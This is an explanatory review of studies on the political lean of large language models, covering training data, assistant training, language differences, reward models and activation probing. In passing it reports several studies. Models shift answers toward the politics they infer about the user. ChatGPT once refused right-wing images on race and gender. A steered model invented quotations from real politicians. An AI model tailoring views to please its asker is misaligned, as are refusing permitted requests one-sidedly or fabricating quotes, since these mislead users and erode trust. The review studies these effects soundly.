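| Classification | Film reviews | News articles |
| Conversation | General conversations | Conversations with US voters |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Political question sessions |
| Summarisation | Scientific papers | Political news |

Each original and fine-tuned model took the Political Compass test repeatedly, with ten different prompts and several settings, for a total of 2,693 complete tests. Fine-tuning on neutral datasets significantly changed the social score in 15 of 16 cases, and fine-tuning on political ones did so in 13 of 16. Each kind of dataset significantly changed the economic score in 11 of 16 cases. Fine-tuning on summaries of scientific papers moved the economic score of Mistral's model by 4.28 points, compared with 2.36 for summaries of political news.

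Kamal and colleagues conclude that the scores change regardless of what the training text is about. They argue that this casts doubt on the test as a measure of a model's bias, because people do not change their politics after reading mathematical formulae.

Their detailed results do not support the stronger claim that content makes no difference. On the social axis, the version trained on political text differed significantly from its neutral counterpart in at least 13 of the 16 comparisons, but not in a consistent direction. For example, general and political conversations moved Llama 3's social score in opposite directions but moved Gemma's in the same direction. Some of these differences may also have nothing to do with politics, because film reviews and news articles differ in many other ways.

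### Why the experiments disagree

The two studies tested different predictions. Feng and colleagues separated left-wing from right-wing text, whereas Kamal and colleagues separated political from neutral text. One of Kamal's datasets, of news articles, mixed left, right and centre, and the online-discourse hypothesis does not predict that such a mixture will move a model in any particular direction.

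Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, used text from a known political side, with better controls. They took Llama 2, an open model trained on very little Chinese, and further pretrained separate versions on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news articles that the government had scripted, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or general web pages without the state material. Every version then received the same supervised fine-tuning on English instructions.

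GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with the answers of a version that had not been trained on the Chinese documents. When the questions were in Chinese, a version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. Training on the other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on general web pages said it is, while the version trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

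The 80% is how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. But all three versions had extra training in Chinese, so the comparison between the three sets shows that the content of the documents mattered. The effect remained after supervised fine-tuning, so political content from pretraining can affect a chatbot's answers. It might be weaker in a commercial model, because the experiment included no preference training. Llama 2 was also trained on the articles late in its training, when new text tends to have more influence.

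Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, instead used preference training based on English party manifestos to push two finished chatbots toward left-wing or right-wing views. The models' opinions on policy statements then shifted almost equally in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Training a model on one political topic can also shift its views on others, and *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) covers ways to limit this.

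| Study | What changed | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Further pretraining on left, centre or right text | Political Compass; detecting hate speech and misinformation | Shifts generally toward the text's side, most of them small |
| Kamal and colleagues | Fine-tuning on political or neutral tasks | Political Compass and a similar test | Shifts after both, without a consistent direction |
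| Waight and colleagues | Further pretraining on Chinese documents | Comparisons of free-text answers | Largest shift after scripted news |
| Weeber and colleagues | Preference training on left or right manifestos | Agreement with policy statements | Similar shifts in five languages |

The stage and task of the training probably explain part of the disagreement between these results. Further pretraining has a model predict an article's arguments word by word. Fine-tuning it to classify articles mainly teaches it to produce the correct label, which it can do without learning to argue for either side. Kamal and colleagues also used a light fine-tuning method that adjusts few of a model's parameters, but so did Waight and Weeber and their colleagues, so the method alone does not explain the lack of a clear direction in Kamal and colleagues' results.

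The amount of further training text may matter less than how well a model already handles the language. Llama 2's original training included relatively little Chinese, and 6,400 articles were enough to shift most of its answers in that language. RoBERTa already handled English well, which may be why most of its shifts were small.

Training on film reviews or mathematics could change a model's Political Compass coordinates just by making it answer "strongly" more often or agree more readily. A change in score after training on political text is therefore weak evidence that the text's politics caused it, unless control models were trained for just as long on neutral text or on text from the other side.

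### The same questions in many languages

Comparisons between languages began with small tests of ChatGPT. Retzlaff (2024), in *Political Biases of ChatGPT in Different Languages*, gave the GPT-4 version a 36-statement test in English, French, German and Italian, with only about five runs per language. Nearly all the results were left-libertarian.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass test to seven open chatbots in 14 languages, using 11 wordings of the instructions. In most languages, larger models scored further toward the libertarian left. The smaller Aya model's scores were spread around the centre, while the larger one's clustered tightly on the libertarian left in almost every language. Slovenian, Turkish, Polish and Persian did not follow this pattern. In Turkish, the smaller Aya model scored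 on the authoritarian right, and the larger one scored closer to the centre.

The study did not examine the text in those four languages, so it cannot show whether more conservative writing caused the exceptions. Poor command of a language could produce some of the same results. Llama 3.1 officially supports eight languages, but none of these four. A model that only partly understands a statement will answer more randomly and score closer to the centre, as the smallest models do in English. Poor command cannot explain every exception, because Aya supports Turkish, Polish and Persian.

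Missing answers are another possible cause. On average, the smaller Llama model gave no usable answer to 0.5 of the 62 statements in English and 29.3 in Russian. (The study's text treats these figures as percentages, but its table labels them as counts, which fits their spread.) If a missing answer adds nothing to the score, the Russian result will look more moderate whatever the model's politics. However, missing answers do not explain all of the variation, because Alibaba's Qwen models answered almost everything in every language, and the largest model's social scores still differed significantly in 43 of the 91 language pairs.

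The exceptions also vary from study to study. In *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), Persian answers were on the same side of neutral as English ones and about twice as far from it. For several languages, including German, Spanish and Russian, the margin of error included zero. One study's ranking of languages is therefore a poor guide to the politics of the people who write in them.

Before their training experiment, Weeber and colleagues compared chatbots' answers in the five Western languages. They tested 15 chatbots on 239 statements from European voting advice websites, then kept the six whose answers varied least when the wording changed, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models' overall left-right position in the other four languages did not differ significantly from their position in English, although surveys show that public opinion varies considerably between European countries. The clearest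 difference on a specific issue was on environmental protection, which the models supported more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

This, like the Swiss referendum test in four languages, is evidence against the idea that a model learns separate political views from each language's writing. It does not rule out an influence from online writing in general. English makes up most of the training text of many models, and the manifesto experiment showed that opinions learned in English can carry over to other languages. ChatGPT's answers to a German user could therefore reflect American writing more than German writing.

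### Language effects that depend on the topic

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, did find differences between languages. It covered about 74,000 passages from 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. On each topic in each language, each model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between that model's passages for and against.

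Only 12% of the total variation in this position was systematic. The other 88% came from differences between passages with the same model, language and topic, mainly because the prompts were worded differently. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, which is about 7% of the total. The choice of model accounted for 12% of the systematic variation.

Nearly all of the language effect depended on the topic, so no language was more conservative throughout. The models also shared much of the pattern, with each model's results correlating at 0.61 with the average of the other ten. Overlapping training text could explain this, but so could the translations, since every model received the same ones. Excluding refusals did not remove the language effect. When Amayuelas and colleagues compared the pattern with data on cultural values, the match was no better than chance.

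The method also cannot show which language produces the more left-wing answers, because it defines the middle separately for each language, using passages the model wrote in that language. If the model's arguments for one side are more forceful in Greek than in English, its neutral passages can seem to lean differently in the two languages even when their content is the same.

### Language or developer?

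In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models from different countries using their descriptions of 3,991 political figures rather than their answers to a questionnaire. Each model wrote its descriptions in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how positively each description portrayed the person.

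American models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models writing in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favourable to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Across all the models, descriptions in Russian were more critical of the West, while those in English, French and Spanish resembled one another.

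These results mix the effects of language and developer. For example, the Russian model YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, while Claude supports all six languages, so Russian text may make up a larger share of YandexGPT's training data than of Claude's. Russian law and Yandex's policies could also affect YandexGPT's answers.

Comparing models from one country in one language removes part of this problem. Buyl and colleagues found that, in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with equality, inclusion and the environment, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini in this respect. The American companies probably train on much of the same English web text, so these differences suggest that filtering or assistant training matters as well. The study did not measure the developers' politics or try to identify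 causes, so its evidence does not fully support its title.

Bias in Chinese models has a more direct explanation than training text. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Waight and colleagues also compared the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese. Such a large gap in both languages seems more likely to come from the developer's choices than from Chinese web text.

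### State media in the training data

For that reason, Waight and colleagues used American models in most of their audits. They first checked whether Chinese state media reaches training data. In CulturaX, an open collection of web text, 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with scripted news or with articles from a state-approved app, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the material in the data.

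OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers tested whether commercial models had memorised state-media text. They gave the models the first half of each of 1,000 distinctive state-media phrases, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word. Those rates were at least as high as the rates for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

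They then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants judged which answer was more favourable, using translations so that both answers were in the same language. They chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time when the subject was China, but only 52.8% of the time when it was not. A general tendency to write more positively in Chinese would have raised both figures. The pattern also appeared with questions real users had asked.

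The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Where press freedom was low, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were more favourable to the government in the country's own language than in English. Where press freedom was high, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the English ones were slightly more so. The pattern remained when Chinese or Spanish replaced English as the comparison language, but it did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China instead of the country itself.

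These checks make it unlikely that poor translation explains the whole pattern, but the 37-country result is still a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also differ from other countries in wealth and in how much people write online in their languages. Models may also get less assistant training in some of those languages, which could leave their answers more influenced by the pretraining text. The Llama 2 experiment makes the influence of state media more plausible than any of the audits could alone.

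The audits measure support for a government, which is different from a left-right lean. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they produce a lot of text with consistent phrasing, in a language that is rare in training data and largely confined to one country. English is common in training data and used in many countries, and left-leaning newspapers, blogs and Reddit users do not work from a common script. A similar mechanism could still move ChatGPT to the left, but each partisan document in English would probably have much less effect than a scripted article had on Llama 2's answers in Chinese.

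## What assistant training adds

The experiment with scripted Chinese news showed that pretraining text can change a model's politics. But when researchers first compared base models with finished chatbots, they found the left lean only in the chatbots, which suggested that it came from assistant training.

### Early comparisons with base models

For *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado gave 24 chatbots 11 political tests, ten times each, in December 2023 and January 2024. On the Political Compass they averaged −3.69 on economic questions and −4.19 on social ones. Most of the other tests also put them left of centre, although the Nolan Test classed most of them as centrist. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families took the same tests and scored close to the centre. If pretraining had already made the models left-wing, the base models should have leaned left too.

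A year earlier, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, had compared nine models with the American public. They used 1,498 Pew survey questions and took the probability that each model gave to each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 groups, such as liberals or people over 65:

similarity = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

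The distance is how many steps along the answer scale one set of answers must move, on average, to match the other. If everyone in a group picks the first of four options and the model always picks the second, the distance is 1 and the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

The change is visible in two OpenAI models, a base model and one that had gone through preference training. Motoki and colleagues also tested the preference-trained model.

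| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

After assistant training, the groups closest to the model changed from moderates and people on low incomes to liberals and people on high incomes. But the model became less similar to every group, though the drop was smallest for liberals. The trained model typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single answer, whereas real liberals disagree with one another. A tuned model from another company, AI21 Labs, still resembled the base models, so assistant training doesn't always have this effect.

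Perez and colleagues (2022), working mainly at Anthropic, had a language model write large sets of statements that liberals or conservatives would agree with. They tested models with different amounts of preference training on these statements. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, more training made the models agree more often with both kinds of statement, but the increase was larger for the liberal ones. Part of the change was therefore a general increase in agreement, and the rest was a net shift to the left.

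Newer models show a similar shift. The revised version of *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compares how the base and assistant versions of three models answered American survey questions. On its scale for the 2022 survey, strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. The assistant versions all scored around −2.75, which put Alibaba's Qwen 3.4 points to the left of its base version, Falcon 2.9 and Meta's Llama 1.0. Llama moved least because its base version was already at −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats.

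The training also made the answers more politically consistent. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the assistant versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. This is some evidence against the bundling version of the online-discourse hypothesis, which predicts that positions on separate issues already go together in a base model. But a base model that had learned which positions go together would still give a mixture if it often answered at random.

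### How noise produces a moderate score

Base models are bad at answering questionnaires because they continue documents instead of following instructions. In Rozado's 2024 tests, 42% of their responses were invalid, compared with 11% of the chatbots'. Software sorted the responses into the permitted answers, but its classifications of the base models' responses matched Rozado's only 56% of the time. The base models' scores were mostly indistinguishable from those produced by random answers, and Rozado called the base-model results inconclusive.

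Random answers can make a model's political lean look smaller than it is. Suppose a test has 60 statements and scores each left-wing answer −1 and each right-wing answer +1. A model that understands every statement gives 45 left-wing answers and 15 right-wing ones, so its average is (15 − 45)/60, or −0.50. Another model understands only 20 of the statements. It gives 15 left-wing answers and 5 right-wing ones on those, and guesses on the other 40, which adds about 20 answers to each side. Its total is then about 35 left-wing answers to 25 right-wing ones, for an average of about −0.17. The second model's measured lean is only a third of the first's, although both lean equally on the statements they understand.

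Agreeing with everything can have the same effect. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, calculated a score from two numbers, each of which is the share of agreement minus the share of disagreement:

score = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2

Faulborn and colleagues tested three model families with 89 statements and 30 versions of the prompt. In all three families, the assistant versions were to the left of the base versions. The base models scored around zero, with large margins of error. A model that agrees with every statement also scores zero. One Llama 2 base model was moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when the prompt included "please respond".

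*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* dropped a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it supported every policy when "Support" was listed first and opposed every policy when "Oppose" was. The three remaining base models gave mostly the same answers in both orders, so their moderate scores are not just the result of random answers. However, a model that always answered "Support" would also pass this check.

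Noise can also exaggerate the effect of assistant training. Neuman and colleagues tested the base and assistant versions of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 12 political scales, and the assistant version was 11% more liberal on average. Most of the difference comes from an index of sexism. The base model strongly agreed with every statement in the index, including that many women interpret innocent remarks as sexist, while the assistant version disagreed with them all. Without that index, the average difference is about 3%. On Pew's ideology scale, both versions had the most liberal score possible.

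Neuman and colleagues also asked seven chatbots to estimate how they would have answered without fine-tuning, and the estimates came to 11% as well. But a chatbot has no record of its earlier versions' answers, so the match is probably a coincidence.

### A weaker lean before assistant training

Researchers can avoid some of this noise by letting base models write freely. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) had 20 chatbots and six base models write policy recommendations and comment on 290 public figures. Rozado counted phrases that each party favours in Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans, and used GPT-4o mini to rate the political leaning of the recommendations and the tone toward each figure.

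On all three measures, the base models leaned left, but less than the chatbots. Only the questionnaires put them at the centre. This affects how to interpret the 2024 results, because Rozado found a lean when using tests better suited to the models. Rozado warns that incoherent text may make the base models' lean look smaller than it is, but the phrase count may exaggerate it, because Democrats' favourite phrases may be more common in everyday English.

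*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* compared versions of OLMo 3 from several stages of training, collecting 2,160 answers to each policy statement from each version. All versions took the same side on each of the eight policy issues. The base model's positions were weaker, and on two issues they were not statistically significant.

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) put worked examples in the prompt because the Llama and OLMo base models otherwise gave no yes-or-no answers. With these examples, assistant training had a small or moderate effect on most questions, but in a few cases, including one about stay-at-home parenting, it reversed the direction of the bias.

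In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) questions whether assistant training creates a political lean at all. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to the same base and assistant versions of Llama that Neuman and colleagues tested. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" with a warning of disaster, and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The assistant version gave neutral descriptions or summaries of both sides. Tam argues that the left lean in other studies may therefore come from questions that force the model to choose an answer.

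That explanation accounts for some of the questionnaire results, but not the lean in chatbots' free writing. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found that summaries that include both sides can still give one more space. Tam's examples do show why a base model is hard to place on a single scale. It writes in whichever voice the opening words suggest, and assistant training replaces those voices with a much more uniform one.

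The evidence now suggests that the political lean begins in pretraining and grows during assistant training. Rozado suggested in 2024 that assistant training could instead be politically neutral and still bring out a lean from pretraining, because it teaches the model to give coherent answers. Comparing a base model with a chatbot cannot rule this out.

### Reward models trained on preferences and on facts

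Reward models' scores show what preference training encourages. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found the left lean in reward models by comparing their scores on 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements, each pair on the same topic. In one pair, according to MIT News' *Study: Some language reward models exhibit political bias*, the left-wing statement is that the law should mandate paid family leave, and the right-wing one is that employers should decide. Among the three public models trained on human preferences, the larger ones leaned further left, although the models' training data also differed.

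Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models only to prefer true statements, such as that the British Museum is in London, to false ones, such as that the Danube is the longest river in Africa. They trained one for each combination of three sizes of Pythia, an open base model, and four collections of facts. Eleven of the 12 reward models gave higher scores to left-wing statements.

The obvious explanations don't account for this. The political content that the researchers removed before training made up at most about 2% of any collection. They also tested whether false statements and right-wing statements shared some habit of style, such as using "not" more often, by training a very simple model that used only three-word sequences. It reproduced the lean on only one of the four collections, the facts that language models had written.

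The lean varied widely by topic. Each figure below is the overall effect plus the published estimate for that topic. A negative number means left-wing statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
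| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

If the lean followed the facts, it should be strongest on topics where the scientific evidence is strongest, such as climate change, and weak on questions of value. But the models trained on facts leaned much further left on labour unions than on climate change. The models trained on preferences leaned left on climate change, but almost exactly as much on animal rights, where the main dispute is about values.

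The distinction between facts and values also limits what the experiment can show about truth. Whether a government should tax carbon depends on values as well as on facts, such as whether human activity is warming the planet. Most of the statement pairs concern policy choices like this one. Knowing where the British Museum is gives no reason to prefer either side on family leave, so the lean must have come from somewhere else. Pythia may have learned to associate left-wing phrasing with reliable text during pretraining, in which case politically neutral training brought out an existing lean. Alternatively, GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, may have made the left-wing ones more convincing.

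### Economic questions with known answers

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested the argument from facts more directly by having 20 models predict the results of studies in leading economics and finance journals. The main comparison used 878 findings on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. On the minimum wage, for example, supporters of free markets would expect less hiring, while supporters of intervention would expect employment not to fall.

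The published result matched the interventionist view in 507 cases (58%) and the market view in 371. This gives the argument from facts some support, since a model whose answers matched the literature would favour the interventionist view more often. But the models also predicted the interventionist results more accurately, getting 70.3% of them right compared with 59.8% of the results that favoured the market. The gap remained when the researchers compared findings of similar difficulty.

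Guessing in line with how often each result occurs could produce much of this gap. A model might reliably predict half the results and guess the rest, choosing the interventionist result 58% of the time because that is how often it is correct. It would then get 79% of the interventionist findings right (50% + 0.58 × 50%) and 71% of the market ones, a gap of 8 points compared with the actual 10.5. The real models predicted the interventionist result at a similar rate, about 60% of the time.

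Guessing in that proportion would also produce almost equal numbers of errors in each direction. Per 100 errors, the commercial models made only 2.3 more toward intervention than toward the market, and the open models made 7.3 more. The facts may therefore explain more of the result than Lee and colleagues suggest, especially for commercial models.

They don't explain the whole gap, which varied by model and topic. GPT-4o mini's gap was more than 17 points, while two Claude models did slightly better on the market findings. The gap averaged 20 points on healthcare and 1 on trade. Predicting the effects of a minimum wage is also a different task from saying whether a country should have one.

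### The educated professional voice

If assistant training adds to the lean, it could do so by teaching a model to write like an educated professional. The best evidence for this comes from Santurkar and colleagues, who found that the answers of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. The match with educated people held across most topics. The raters OpenAI described for an earlier model were mostly young and often had college degrees, and almost none were over 65.

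This is a correlation, and it can't separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the raters' own opinions. Santurkar and colleagues point out that nobody outside OpenAI knows who rated its commercial models. The example conversations may also matter, since the assistant-training data for OLMo contains several left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. A direct test of the voice's effect would keep the raters and political content the same, but reward a plain style in one model and a professional style in another.

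### The kind and helpful persona

Astral Codex Ten's theory, which remains a conjecture, is that a model rewarded for being nice and helpful learns to answer every question as a nice, helpful person would. In Perez and colleagues' experiments, training also made models more sympathetic to Buddhism, which raters are unlikely to have rewarded directly. Under this theory, a model that associates kindness with both Buddhists and liberals could pick up the views of both.

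Some evidence limits how much the persona can explain. Astral Codex Ten notes that Perez and colleagues trained their models without the usual rewards for harmlessness. The models still moved left, so a shift can happen without raters punishing harmful answers. Fulay and colleagues didn't reward their models for kindness of any sort, and most still leaned left. Neuman and colleagues also base part of their case for the persona on chatbots' explanations of their own answers, which are poor evidence of how training works.

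A chatbot may also adapt its answers to the person who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models moved to the right when the prompt described the user as a conservative Republican. The shifts to the right were eight times as large as the shifts to the left, and the models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest. This would make sense if the models normally answered as though a left-leaning researcher were asking. Assistant training may not be the cause, since Perez and colleagues found that larger models matched the user's politics more and that preference training made little difference.

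### Avoiding abusive text

Companies train chatbots not to write racist, sexist or otherwise abusive text. If such text in the training data often appears alongside right-wing views, a model could learn to avoid ordinary conservative positions too. The clearest sign of this is that in early 2024 ChatGPT refused to create right-wing images about race and transgender people.

There is much less evidence that the same thing happens with opinions in general. In Neuman and colleagues' comparison, the largest shifts were on the scales for sexism and right-wing authoritarianism, the second of which includes a call for a "mighty leader" to destroy "radical new ways". Without those two scales, the assistant version is about 1% more conservative than the base model. In that pair of models, training seems to have reduced agreement with hostile statements without moving the model left on the other scales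 overall.

The topics on which models lean furthest left also count against this explanation. According to *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, most models are to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On immigration, where abusive language is probably more common, most are between the two parties. Training models to avoid abuse could explain some one-sided refusals, but it could hardly explain a preference for public healthcare.

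### Deliberate steering

A developer can move a model left or right with little data. Rozado made "LeftWingGPT" by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 passages from left-leaning magazines and authors, together with generated left-wing answers, and made "RightWingGPT" with about 32,000 right-leaning passages and answers. Each model moved to the intended side on political tests. The title of *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) therefore seems too strong, since Rozado moved GPT-3.5 to the right after OpenAI had already trained it as an assistant. Phan and colleagues also reduced Qwen's lean with their consistency training.

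Grok is the best-known commercial attempt to avoid a left lean, and it has had mixed results. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its answers varied so much that this was not significantly different from zero. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* also found that Grok models were the most conservative on average, but every model it tested on the voter survey was on the Democratic side of the scale.

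The tests provide no evidence that OpenAI moved ChatGPT to the left on purpose. Rozado warns against reading them that way and says the lean could be an unintended effect of raters' instructions or cultural norms. Many companies' models lean in the same direction, which would be strange if each company had planned its model's politics separately. Other developers may have trained their chatbots on ChatGPT's answers, which could explain the similarity, but Rozado doubts that all of them did so enough to cause it.

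### Whether ChatGPT has moved right

Some comparisons suggest that later versions of ChatGPT moved to the right. Faulborn and colleagues found GPT-3.5 clearly on the left and GPT-4 close to the centre. But their score includes neutral answers, so a model can move closer to zero, the centre, just by giving more of them. Suppose a model agrees with 80% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, and does the reverse with right-wing ones. Its score is −0.6. If half of its answers become neutral and the rest split as before, its score is −0.3, although 80% of its non-neutral answers still favour the left.

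By contrast, Rozado's 2025 ranking, which combined all four methods, found GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o more biased than GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found almost no difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the Political Compass statements. Both scored between −1.10 and −1.18 on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right).

The newest results depend even more on the task. When *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* had models vote on bills as members of Congress, GPT-5.4 was among the most conservative, though still to the left of the typical Republican. On the voter survey, GPT-4o was among the most liberal and further left than the average strong Democrat. These are different tests, so the contrast doesn't show a change between versions. In June 2026, GPT-5.5's answers were the most one-sidedly left-leaning in the Washington Post's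 test, and in October GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat almost every time it named a candidate. If ChatGPT moved to the right after GPT-3.5, it has not kept moving steadily in that direction.

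## Looking for political direction inside the model

Comparisons between base models and chatbots rely on what the models write, and two different models can write the same thing. Two chatbots might both support higher taxes on the rich. One has learned which policies, parties and vocabularies go together, and its usual answers fit the left-wing part of that pattern. The other has learned only that approval often follows a sentence about taxing the rich. Asking each to answer as a Republican would probably show which one has learned the wider pattern, but not whether its usual answers come from a position within that pattern or from separate habits on each issue. Balanced answers are ambiguous too, because training can teach a model to present both sides whatever its lean would otherwise be.

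Researchers with access to a model's internals can look instead at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for 9,493 common words. They used pairs of opposites to build one scale from liberal to conservative and another from good to bad. When the model had no instructions, a word's place on one scale was almost unrelated to its place on the other (a correlation of 0.02). When the prompt told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat, words nearer the liberal end tended to be nearer the good end (0.75). When it was told to respond as a conservative Republican, words nearer the conservative end did (0.79). The prompt "Respond as a helpful AI assistant" produced only a weak correlation (0.21).

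The model therefore distinguished liberal from conservative in every condition, but it linked approval to one side mainly when role-playing a partisan. But a weak link across thousands of ordinary words does not rule out a preference on particular policies.

### How a linear probe works

The usual tool for finding a political scale in the activations is a linear probe. A researcher starts with people or texts that already have a political score, gives each one to the model and records the activations at a chosen point in the network. A program then fits a weighted sum:

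predicted score = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

The x's are the activations and the θ's are the weights, which are the same for everyone. The program finds the weights that minimize the squared errors, usually with a penalty on large weights to avoid fitting chance patterns in the sample. The probe is then tested on how well it predicts the scores of people or texts not used in the fitting.

As an example, suppose a model had only two activations, and politicians' scores ran from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative).

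| Politician | x₁ | x₂ | Known score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Weights of 0.3 and −0.1 reproduce all three scores. For A, the sum is 0.3 × (−1) − 0.1 × 2 = −0.5. A fourth politician, D, has activations of 1 and 0, so the probe predicts 0.3. If D's real score is close to that, it is some evidence that the probe works for politicians other than the first three.

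The weights also define a direction, (0.3, −0.1). To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model is writing. Adding −5 times the direction to D's activations gives (−0.5, 0.5), which lowers the predicted score from 0.3 to −0.2. The arithmetic guarantees this drop even if the model never used these numbers, so the researcher has to check whether the text becomes more liberal.

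### Legislators, news outlets and steered essays

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, applied this method to three small open chatbots, Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. They used it to predict the DW-NOMINATE scores of 552 American politicians from the 2019–2021 Congress. These scores place politicians who vote alike close together. The researchers prompted each model for a statement by a named politician and recorded its activations just before it began the statement. They fitted a separate probe to each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Each probe learned from half of the politicians and predicted the scores of the other half.

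The best single head in each model predicted the order of the unseen politicians with a correlation of about 0.85. With randomly shuffled scores, the best heads reached only about 0.15, so picking the luckiest of a thousand probes does not explain the result. More flexible, non-linear probes did hardly any better.

However, a probe that detected only each politician's party could produce just as high a correlation. If two parties are the same size and every Democrat's score is to the left of every Republican's, party alone gives a rank correlation of 0.87. The overall figure therefore cannot show whether the models separate moderates from radicals within a party, but separate correlations for each party would.

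Without refitting, the same probes also predicted where independent raters had placed 400 American news outlets from left to right, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. This is better evidence of a general left-right scale, because news outlets have no voting records in Congress. But the training text probably includes many descriptions of Fox News as conservative, so the correlations may reflect the outlets' reputations in that text.

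Kim and colleagues tested steering by pushing the most predictive heads left or right by varying amounts while generating 1,134 short statements on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. GPT-4o rated the slant of each statement. The correlation between the push and the slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion. When pushed to the right on same-sex marriage, Llama 2 wrote first that people should be able to marry whomever they choose, then that marriage is between a man and a woman. Stronger pushes than those in the main test made most of the text incoherent.

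GPT-4o rated the statements generated without steering as liberal on average. But on ordinary essays by the same models, the probes' average reading was slightly conservative for all three. Different prompts may explain part of this conflict, but it still shows that a probe's zero is not necessarily the political centre, so a raw reading cannot establish whether a chatbot leans liberal or conservative.

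### From votes to tweets

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) fitted probes to the activations of the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. It used tweets rather than voting records because a language model has to reproduce how partisans talk, which voting records don't show. Given one Republican tweet and one Democratic tweet, the probe ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. When asked outright for the author's party, the model was right 64% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that the activations contain more information about party than the model's answers reveal.

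Steering along this direction could reverse the stance of the model's text. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with text about "more equitable and effective" healthcare when steered left, and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. It also invented quotations from real politicians on whichever side it was steered toward. Removing the direction did not reliably make the text neutral. The completion about Medicare for All became conservative, while one about repealing Obamacare still leaned left. If the model has an overall lean, this direction does not account for all of it.

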